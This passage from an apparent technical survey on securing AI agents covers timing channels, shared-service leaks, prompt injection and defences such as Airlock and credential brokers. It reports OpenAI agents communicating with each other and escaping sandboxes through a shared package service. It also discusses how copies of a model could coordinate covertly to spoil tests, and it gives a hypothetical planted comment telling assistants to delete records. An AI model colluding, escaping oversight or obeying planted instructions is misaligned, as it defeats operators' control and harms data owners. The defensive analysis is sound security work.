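Imprecise clocks would suit many agents. An agent that edits and tests ordinary code rarely needs microsecond accuracy, although one that tunes software for speed does. The model itself has no clock. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that the current date reaches a model only as text, in its instructions or in a tool's output. The model's lack of a clock does not protect the operator against timing channels, because the programs that the agent runs in its sandbox can read the computer's timers directly. Lipner's difficulty also remains, since replies from the network provide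 timing information from outside.

#### Dividing up the hardware

Another approach removes the interference instead of hiding it. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom, Chothia and colleagues (2019) argued that an operating system should separate programs in time as strictly as it separates them in memory. They implemented this separation in the formally verified seL4 kernel.

A modified version of the seL4 kernel sorts programs into groups that must not communicate. It gives each group its own part of the large shared cache and its own copy of most of the kernel. The smaller caches inside each processor core are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them when it switches from one group to another. Clearing takes longer if the last group changed more data, so a program could use the delay to send a signal. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the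 next group.

Software alone cannot close every timing channel. Ge and colleagues found that some processors had internal state that the kernel could not fully clear. Groups of programs running at the same time on different cores can also slow each other down by competing for the links to memory.

*Microarchitectural Timing Channels and Their Prevention on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (Wistoff et al., 2021) describes a hardware approach to the clearing problem. A new instruction resets the core's internal state, which closed all five channels tested with negligible hardware overhead. Operators cannot add an instruction to the processors they buy, so this helps only if manufacturers adopt it.

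The larger drawback of partitioning is that each group's unused share must sit idle. This would be particularly wasteful for agents, because their sandboxes have little to do during calls to the model. When Abdollahi and colleagues timed 12 kinds of agent task, these calls took up more than 70% of the time between request and answer. An ordinary host gives that time to other guests, but a host with strict time slots would leave much of it unused.

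#### Separate machines

Putting guests on different computers removes most of these channels, because the guests no longer share a processor or cache. The number of extra computers needed depends on how finely the operator separates the guests. Suppose each computer holds 64 guests and an operator runs 10,000 agents, which fill 157 computers. If the operator sorts the agents into five groups and never mixes groups on one computer, each group leaves at most one computer partly empty, so the total is at most 161. A small operator with five groups of three agents would need five computers instead of one. Giving each of the 10,000 agents its own computer would take 10,000 computers, although they could be much smaller.

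Large operators therefore have little excuse for putting guests with very different secrets on the same host. Separating guests by group does not stop agents in the same group from signalling to each other, so the operator has to decide in advance which agents must not communicate.

Separate computers may still share storage, power and a network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers how to limit leaks into and out of whole racks of servers through channels other than their monitored data links. It concludes that component costs would not prevent operators from limiting such leaks to around a kilobit a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak, so the limit would protect a model's weights well, but a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

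#### Delaying the agent's requests

An agent can also signal through the timing of requests it is allowed to make, if someone outside can see when they arrive. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows. It states that covert channels cannot be completely eliminated, and aims to leave only slow ones that an operator can model and monitor.

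The length of the window determines how fast information can leak and how long requests wait. Suppose each window lasts ten seconds and lets through at most one request, and an observer can see only whether a request was sent. The observer gets at most one bit every ten seconds, and at that rate a 256-bit key takes about 43 minutes to leak. But a request waits five seconds on average, so a task that makes 200 requests one after another takes nearly 17 minutes longer. Few users would accept that delay for routine work, but it may be reasonable for an agent that handles a company's signing keys.

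### How much agents change the risk

No public incident up to early December 2026 appears to have depended on a timing channel. OpenAI says that some of its agents collaborated through "side channels" during training, but its examples are notes the agents left in shared services, which are storage channels in the terms used here.

Another incident in July 2026 came closer to a covert timing channel. OpenAI says that agents using its models went outside the limits set for them during tests at AISI, which noticed after its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to the security company NeuralTrust, one agent inferred another program's activity from a shared cache of recent name lookups. The other program was not cooperating, so this was a side channel rather than a covert one, and NeuralTrust's account does not show that it depended on timing.

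The absence of timing attacks in these incidents is only weak evidence that agents cannot carry them out, because the agents had easier methods and used them. As operators close the easier routes, an agent that keeps searching has more reason to try the hardware. A timing signal would also be harder to detect than a note in a file, which investigators can read later. The signal leaves at most a slight irregularity in a host's performance, and few operators would record that in enough detail to recognise it.

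The danger of a timing channel depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent already has free access to the internet, the channel adds almost no danger, because the agent can send a secret out much faster in an ordinary message. The risk is greatest when an operator gives an agent a valuable secret and no network access, then runs it on the same host as another agent that does have network access. The first agent is then isolated only if the two cannot signal to each other. Moving one of them to another host costs very little and is much more reliable than trying to add enough noise to the channel.

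A side channel is a more immediate concern than a covert channel for most operators, because the agent needs no partner. The VMScape attack read secrets from the host program that ran the guest's devices. Agent sandboxes often keep credentials on the host so that the guest cannot reach them, but that protection is weaker if the guest can infer what is in the host's memory. Operators can keep credentials on a separate machine, make them expire quickly and promptly install patches for processor flaws, even if the patches slow the host by a few per cent.

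#### Copies of one model

A covert channel needs a sender and a receiver that run on the same hardware at about the same time and follow the same convention. A human attacker sets the convention by writing both programs. Copies of one model in separate guests have had no chance to agree on one, but because they have identical weights and often very similar instructions, they may arrive at the same convention independently, just as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station.

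OpenAI's agents found each other without prior arrangement, but their notes were readable text in a service they had reason to search. First contact through a neighbour's timing signal should be much harder, because an agent that is not looking for the signal cannot distinguish it from ordinary noise. Nobody has published a test of how often copies of a capable model would make contact this way. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on an isolated host, and would be more useful to operators than further argument about the theory.

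Training might also make the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply over one training run. If copies on one host could raise their scores by signalling to each other through the hardware, training would reward that, even if nobody had noticed the channel. Putting copies on different hosts during training removes the opportunity to learn this.

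Limiting a covert channel's capacity does less to prevent coordination between copies of an agent than to prevent theft. A limit of one bit a second would make stealing a database hopelessly slow, but one bit is enough to tell another copy to start or to wait. A very slow channel could therefore spoil a safety test that assumes the copies act independently. Testers who need that assumption should give each copy its own computer, or run the copies one at a time and reset the machine between runs.

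Confidential virtual machines do not eliminate covert timing channels, because they still share the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim that Airlock removes every such channel, and they mention competition for shared resources as a way an agent could signal to a hostile host.

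## Harm through permitted interfaces and shared services

Even if a monitor has no bugs and each agent has a computer to itself, so no neighbour can pick up its timing signals, an agent could still do serious damage with the access its operator gave it. The monitor carries out whatever its rules permit, and nothing in a network packet shows whether a request is useful or disastrous.

### A permitted deletion

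A hypothetical charity keeps the records of 12,000 supporters in an online database. It asks an agent to delete the records of the 900 supporters who have not been in touch since 2020. The agent works in a virtual machine and has a valid credential for reading, changing and deleting records.

Another 2,600 records came from an older system that did not store contact dates, so their date field is blank. The agent writes a query that treats a blank date as a very old one. The database accepts the credential and deletes 3,500 records.

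The agent's request did harm even though every isolation guarantee held, because none of those guarantees covered harm from permitted actions. The agent used only its own virtual machine's memory, and the monitor never lost control of the processor. The request went out through the simulated network card to an address the operator had approved. No information left by any other path, so confinement also held.

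Someone could also cause the same result deliberately. A supporter might write, in the comments field of their own record, that automated assistants should also remove any record without a date. If the agent obeyed, the monitor would handle the same kind of packets going to the same address. The connection would probably also be encrypted, so the monitor could not read the query even if someone had written rules for checking it.

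### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics about its own use, so the company let it write files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

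Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare's compiler was supposed to use the user's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became dangerous only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

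The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could have blocked debugging output to the system directory, but some users might have had good reason to put it there. It could have rejected the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to keep a list of them up to date. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

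Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler. Hardy's group had feared that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage, but their capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

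A capability that covered only the 900 lapsed supporters would have protected the charity's other records. But someone would have had to identify those 900 first, which was most of the work the charity wanted the agent to do.

### Prompt injection

A language model is a much worse deputy than a compiler because it can follow instructions in text it was only meant to process. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. The attack is indirect if the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instructions somewhere the model will read them, as the supporter did with the comments field.

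In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token.

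David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. They can make it rarer, for example by marking which text is data or by training models to give instructions priority over that data. But if a planted instruction works one time in 1,000 and an attacker sends 10,000 emails, about ten will work.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but attackers have beaten such defences often enough that an operator should not rely on them alone.

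Prompt injection also weakens Hardy's remedy. A compiler can present the right capability for each file because its programmer knows which line of code writes the statistics. When an agent asks to delete a record, nobody can reliably tell whether the request came from the operator's task, a supporter's comment or both.

One response is to reduce an agent's authority according to what it reads. David C repeats a rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The charity's agent would then lose the right to delete other people's records as soon as it read a supporter's comment. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's proposer acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

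A system called CaMeL avoids some of this loss. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, the system keeps the plan of action separate from untrusted tool results and checks capabilities before each tool call. A planted comment could then supply a wrong value but could not add a new step. This suits tasks that can be planned in advance, but it is less suitable when the agent has to find out how to proceed, for example by reading the instructions for an unfamiliar service, because following those instructions is part of the task.

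### When virtual machines began to share

CP-40's guests shared so little that they had little opportunity to cause this kind of harm, but the lack of sharing also made it awkward for people to work on the same project.

In the mid-1970s, Bagley, Floto and colleagues at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center ran into this difficulty with a program library for the developers of an experimental operating system. *Sharing Data and Services in a Virtual Machine System* explains that VM/370 divided the necessary information between two programs. The monitor had a record of every user but handled only whole disks, so it had no information about the files on them. CMS, the single-user operating system inside each virtual machine, managed files but had no record of the other users.

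At first, a user's virtual machine connected to the library's disks with write permission, ran the library program and then disconnected. Only one user could connect to a disk at a time. If the program stopped partway through, the user could be left in direct control of the disk with nothing enforcing the library's rules. Bagley and colleagues call this situation intolerable.

The disks were moved to a dedicated virtual machine, and users sent it requests. Software there could check who was asking, whether that person had a right to the file, and whether anyone else was changing it. Temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one user, did the work.

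The researchers also had to let guests communicate. A guest had to execute a function called AUTHORIZE before another guest could interrupt it, and both had to agree before data could be transferred between them. The researchers wrote that the function controlled "the selective breaching of the walls of protection".

This was safer than giving every user write access to the disks, because the service could refuse a request. But the service had authority over everyone's files and acted for many users, as Tymshare's compiler had done. A mistake in its checks could expose the whole library even if the monitor kept every virtual machine separate.

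IBM added similar connections between guests to its products. A simulated channel-to-channel adapter made each of two guests look like an input/output device to the other. In 1976, VM/370 gained the Virtual Machine Communication Facility (VMCF), which let one guest send another up to 2,048 bytes at a time through the monitor. IBM's *45 Years of Mainframe Virtualization* (2012) lists another mechanism, the Inter User Communication Vehicle (IUCV), in a release that reached customers in December 1980.

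Comeau complained in 1982 that all three were essentially ways to pass data between virtual machines, and that programmers had invented new ones instead of extending the original. He thought an architect would try to make an interface complete and durable, whereas a programmer would be satisfied once it did the immediate job. He was objecting to untidy design, but the duplication also makes security harder, because each mechanism is another path the monitor has to check and an administrator has to remember to close.

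A shared service could also greatly expand what a guest could do through an old interface. One VM/370 component, RSCS, ran in its own virtual machine and forwarded files to other computers. Creasy estimated that it served 50,000 users on more than 400 systems within IBM by 1981. A guest could send a file to any of them using only its simulated card punch, even though its own permissions had not changed.

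### A shared service at OpenAI

OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but in July 2026 they used a shared package service to exchange messages and get out of their sandboxes. A package service stores software for programs to download and install. Agents need one for ordinary programming work, so OpenAI's network rules let them contact it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the failure through decades-old principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires every request to pass a check that nothing can bypass. OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could still make outside requests for them. The agents could also leave data in the service for other agents to read, which broke the separation between them. In Hardy's terms, the service was a deputy, because it had network access that the agents lacked.

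OpenAI had already repaired the service once, in early July, after unusual activity by agents disabled it. The company removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the service again, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

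The repairs in OpenAI's August report are therefore designed on the assumption that some component will fail. The company now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, which have two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. Both layers restrict internal as well as external destinations. Other controls are meant to stop a program, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network rules.

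OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that high-risk code can still reach. The company forbids this code to reach the internet, even through another service. If a task needs web content, the code can get stored copies from a service. Other research programs may fetch live pages only if OpenAI approves each case.

The ban on indirect access is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it applies to every shared service and not just the one that failed. It also limits agents, which may be unable to install a newly released package or read the current version of a manual. The service that supplies stored pages is also shared, so it needs the same scrutiny as the package service. It would be safest if agents could read from it but not store anything in it or make it fetch a page.

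OpenAI also changed how its staff respond to alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a security tool flagged suspicious activity to OpenAI on 27 June, but staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. Under the new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

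OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but the June alert also came in time, so the rule that staff should pause when in doubt may matter more than the improved monitoring.

### Putting the checks in a second virtual machine

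*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that may attempt anything. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks each requested action against a written policy and allows or refuses it, so security does not depend on the model behaving well.

The paper applies this view to eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more permission than it needed. The researchers knew how each attack worked before they looked for the principle it broke, so the results are weak evidence that the principles would have prevented the attacks, but better evidence about where operators should look first.

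Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a thorough implementation of this approach. It runs the agent and its supervising program in separate confidential virtual machines, which the processor protects even from the host. The agent's virtual machine cannot use a network card or disk independently and gets all its files and network connections from the second virtual machine, called the Airlock VM.

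When the agent opens a connection, the following happens:

1. A small program beside the agent intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor in the Airlock VM.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the user's policy.
3. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock VM's own network card.
4. The agent has only a fake credential, and the supervisor replaces it with the real one on the way out.

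File requests go to a separate program in the Airlock VM, which checks each one against a list of permitted paths.

#### Who the attacker is and what has to work

Airlock's threat model assumes that the attacker may control the agent from the start and may take over the kernel of its virtual machine. The host's operating system and monitor may also be hostile and may help the agent. Airlock is designed to enforce its policy even when the monitor is hostile, whereas isolation on CP-40 depended entirely on the monitor.

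Airlock still depends on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM, which includes a Linux kernel, the supervisor, the code that serves files and network connections, and the audit service. It also depends on the user choosing a sensible policy. The firmware lets the agent's virtual machine share memory only with the Airlock VM, so an agent that takes over its own kernel gains no new way out of its virtual machine.

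That makes the Airlock VM the obvious target. Its file and network code has to interpret requests from a hostile guest, as a monitor's device code does, and a flaw there could give the agent control of the policy and the credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues partly plan for this by having the audit service copy its records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An agent that captured the Airlock VM could write false records but could not alter those already in the ledger.

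#### What it costs to run

No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board, using software in place of the missing hardware. They checked that the system worked correctly in a separate emulator. They expect less overhead on real hardware, mainly because devices will be able to notify the Airlock VM without going through the host.

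| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between the two virtual machines and back | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Most file operations | Baseline | At most 14% worse |
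| Small writes, each forced to disk at once | Baseline | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

In the signal comparison, the host relays notifications between the two virtual machines. Airlock's firmware delivers them directly, which is faster and harder for the host to observe. The other comparisons use a single virtual machine.

The loss of throughput is less serious than it looks, because even at its slowest the connection between the two virtual machines carried 4.1 gigabits a second, while the board's network card is rated at 2.5. Commands that ran locally during network-heavy tasks still took 39% longer. The slowdown in forcing small writes to disk would matter most to an agent that runs a database in its sandbox.

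A whole task took only 7% longer, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The average comes from 12 tasks, each run six times on both systems. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. The external ledger added 3.6 seconds to the average task, because each new encrypted web connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its record.

These experiments measured speed, not resistance to attack. They show that a system with this degree of separation can run acceptably fast, but not how long the Airlock VM would withstand a capable agent.

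#### What it does not cover

Airlock explicitly excludes physical attacks, denial of service, "semantic correctness of agent outputs, and misuse of authorized remote services". The charity's database is an authorised remote service, so if the charity's agent ran under Airlock, the supervisor would find the database's address on the list, insert the real credential and send the mistaken deletion. A policy could forbid certain types of web request, which would help if the database used a separate type for deletions. The ledger would prove that the agent had contacted the database, but would not list the records it deleted.

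The same limit applies to shared services. If the policy let several agents use one package service, Airlock would forward their requests to it, but someone would still have to make the service safe.

### What the remedies cost in usefulness

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which a computer can enforce it. The charity's monitor handles packets, for example, while the policy the charity cares about concerns supporters. Bagley and colleagues had the same problem because their monitor handled disks and their users cared about files. They solved it by moving the check to a program that worked with files. An operator who wants to prevent harmful but permitted actions has to do something similar.

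#### Narrower permissions

Narrow permissions interfere little with an agent's work when the operator knows the task in advance. The charity could have given the agent a credential that only let it mark records as archived, and had the database delete those records a month later. The agent could still have done its job, and staff would have had a month to notice the 2,600 mistakes. A limit of 1,000 deletions for the whole job would also have allowed the 900 correct ones, but a mistaken agent could still have deleted 1,000 wrong records.

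Permissions are harder to set in advance when the task is open-ended. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task may change as it works. The charity's agent might find duplicate records but lack permission to merge them because nobody had foreseen the need. It would then have to leave them alone or ask for permission.

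Another model could write the permissions for each task, but nobody could prove that those permissions matched the instructions, because a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive. It is safer to let software reduce permissions automatically and to require approval for any increase. Abdollahi and colleagues mention a system, Progent, that works this way. If the system removes a permission by mistake, the agent may fail at its task, but it still cannot do anything that was previously forbidden.

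#### Credentials outside the sandbox

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the real credentials and adds them to the agent's approved requests. Airlock's supervisor and the proxy in *Tracekit Box* both do this. The Tracekit Box proxy adds a secret to one part of a request and only for named websites. It also removes the secret from any reply that repeats it.

A broker interferes less with ordinary work than the other remedies do, because the substitution doesn't affect most programs. The main exceptions are programs that use a key to calculate a signature instead of sending the key, and these need special support. The broker also has to read the agent's traffic to those sites, so it becomes another piece of trusted code with complicated input.

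A broker can stop an agent from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. An agent that never holds the charity's real credential cannot send it to anyone or keep it after the job ends, but can still use it through the broker to delete 3,500 records. *Tracekit Box* acknowledges that it controls whom the agent talks to but not what the agent tells them. It also warns that a permitted site may fetch pages for its callers and so pass the agent's data to other sites, which makes the permitted site another possible deputy.

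A broker could also check the content of requests and refuse large deletions, for example. Somebody would have to write and maintain those checks for every service the agent uses. That work is worthwhile for a payment system or a customer database, but hardly for every website an agent might read.

#### Keeping track of where information came from

Information flow control labels each piece of data and restricts what programs may do with it. The charity's system could label supporters' comments as untrusted and block any deletion those comments had influenced. This would stop the planted instruction but not the agent's own mistake about blank dates.

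A model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the only safe assumption at present is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. Once the agent had read a single untrusted comment, all its later requests would also count as untrusted, so it could not delete anything. The operator could allow exceptions, but someone would have to decide which ones were safe.

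#### Human approval

When an agent in Tracekit Box tries to contact a site that is not on its list, the connection waits up to two minutes for someone to approve it. That person can judge the purpose of the request, which a list of addresses cannot do. The operator can therefore start with a short list without blocking every other site outright.

Asking a person to approve every action would make most agents useless. In the Airlock tests, a task opened 14.6 new encrypted web connections on average. If each approval took 30 seconds, that would add more than seven minutes to a task that now takes a minute and a half. Most of those connections went to the model itself, which an operator would approve only once, but an agent that browses widely would keep asking about new sites.

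People also stop reading the requests they are asked to approve. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a person sees 50 a day, a harmful one will arrive about every 20 working days, and by then the person may be approving out of habit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats people as a weak link for this reason, and two of its eleven attacks exploited that weakness.

Approval works better when the request describes the consequences. Few people would spot the charity's mistake in a database query, but many more would hesitate if asked, "Delete 3,500 of 12,000 records, including 2,600 with no date of contact?" The database or the broker has to produce those numbers, because a misled agent might describe the deletion as routine.

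The operator can also leave approval until the end of the job. Tracekit Box lets a coding agent change files freely inside its virtual machine and returns the result as a list of changes. The system decides whether to apply each file's changes to the user's own copy, and changes to sensitive files need the user's explicit consent. A person can then review the work in one sitting without interrupting the agent.

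This method suits code because code doesn't have to take effect immediately. For payments or messages that normally do, the operator would have to add a delay. A system could hold an agent's emails for an hour or limit its spending to £50 a day. Either measure would make the agent slower or less capable, but it would still be much more useful than one that has to ask before every step.
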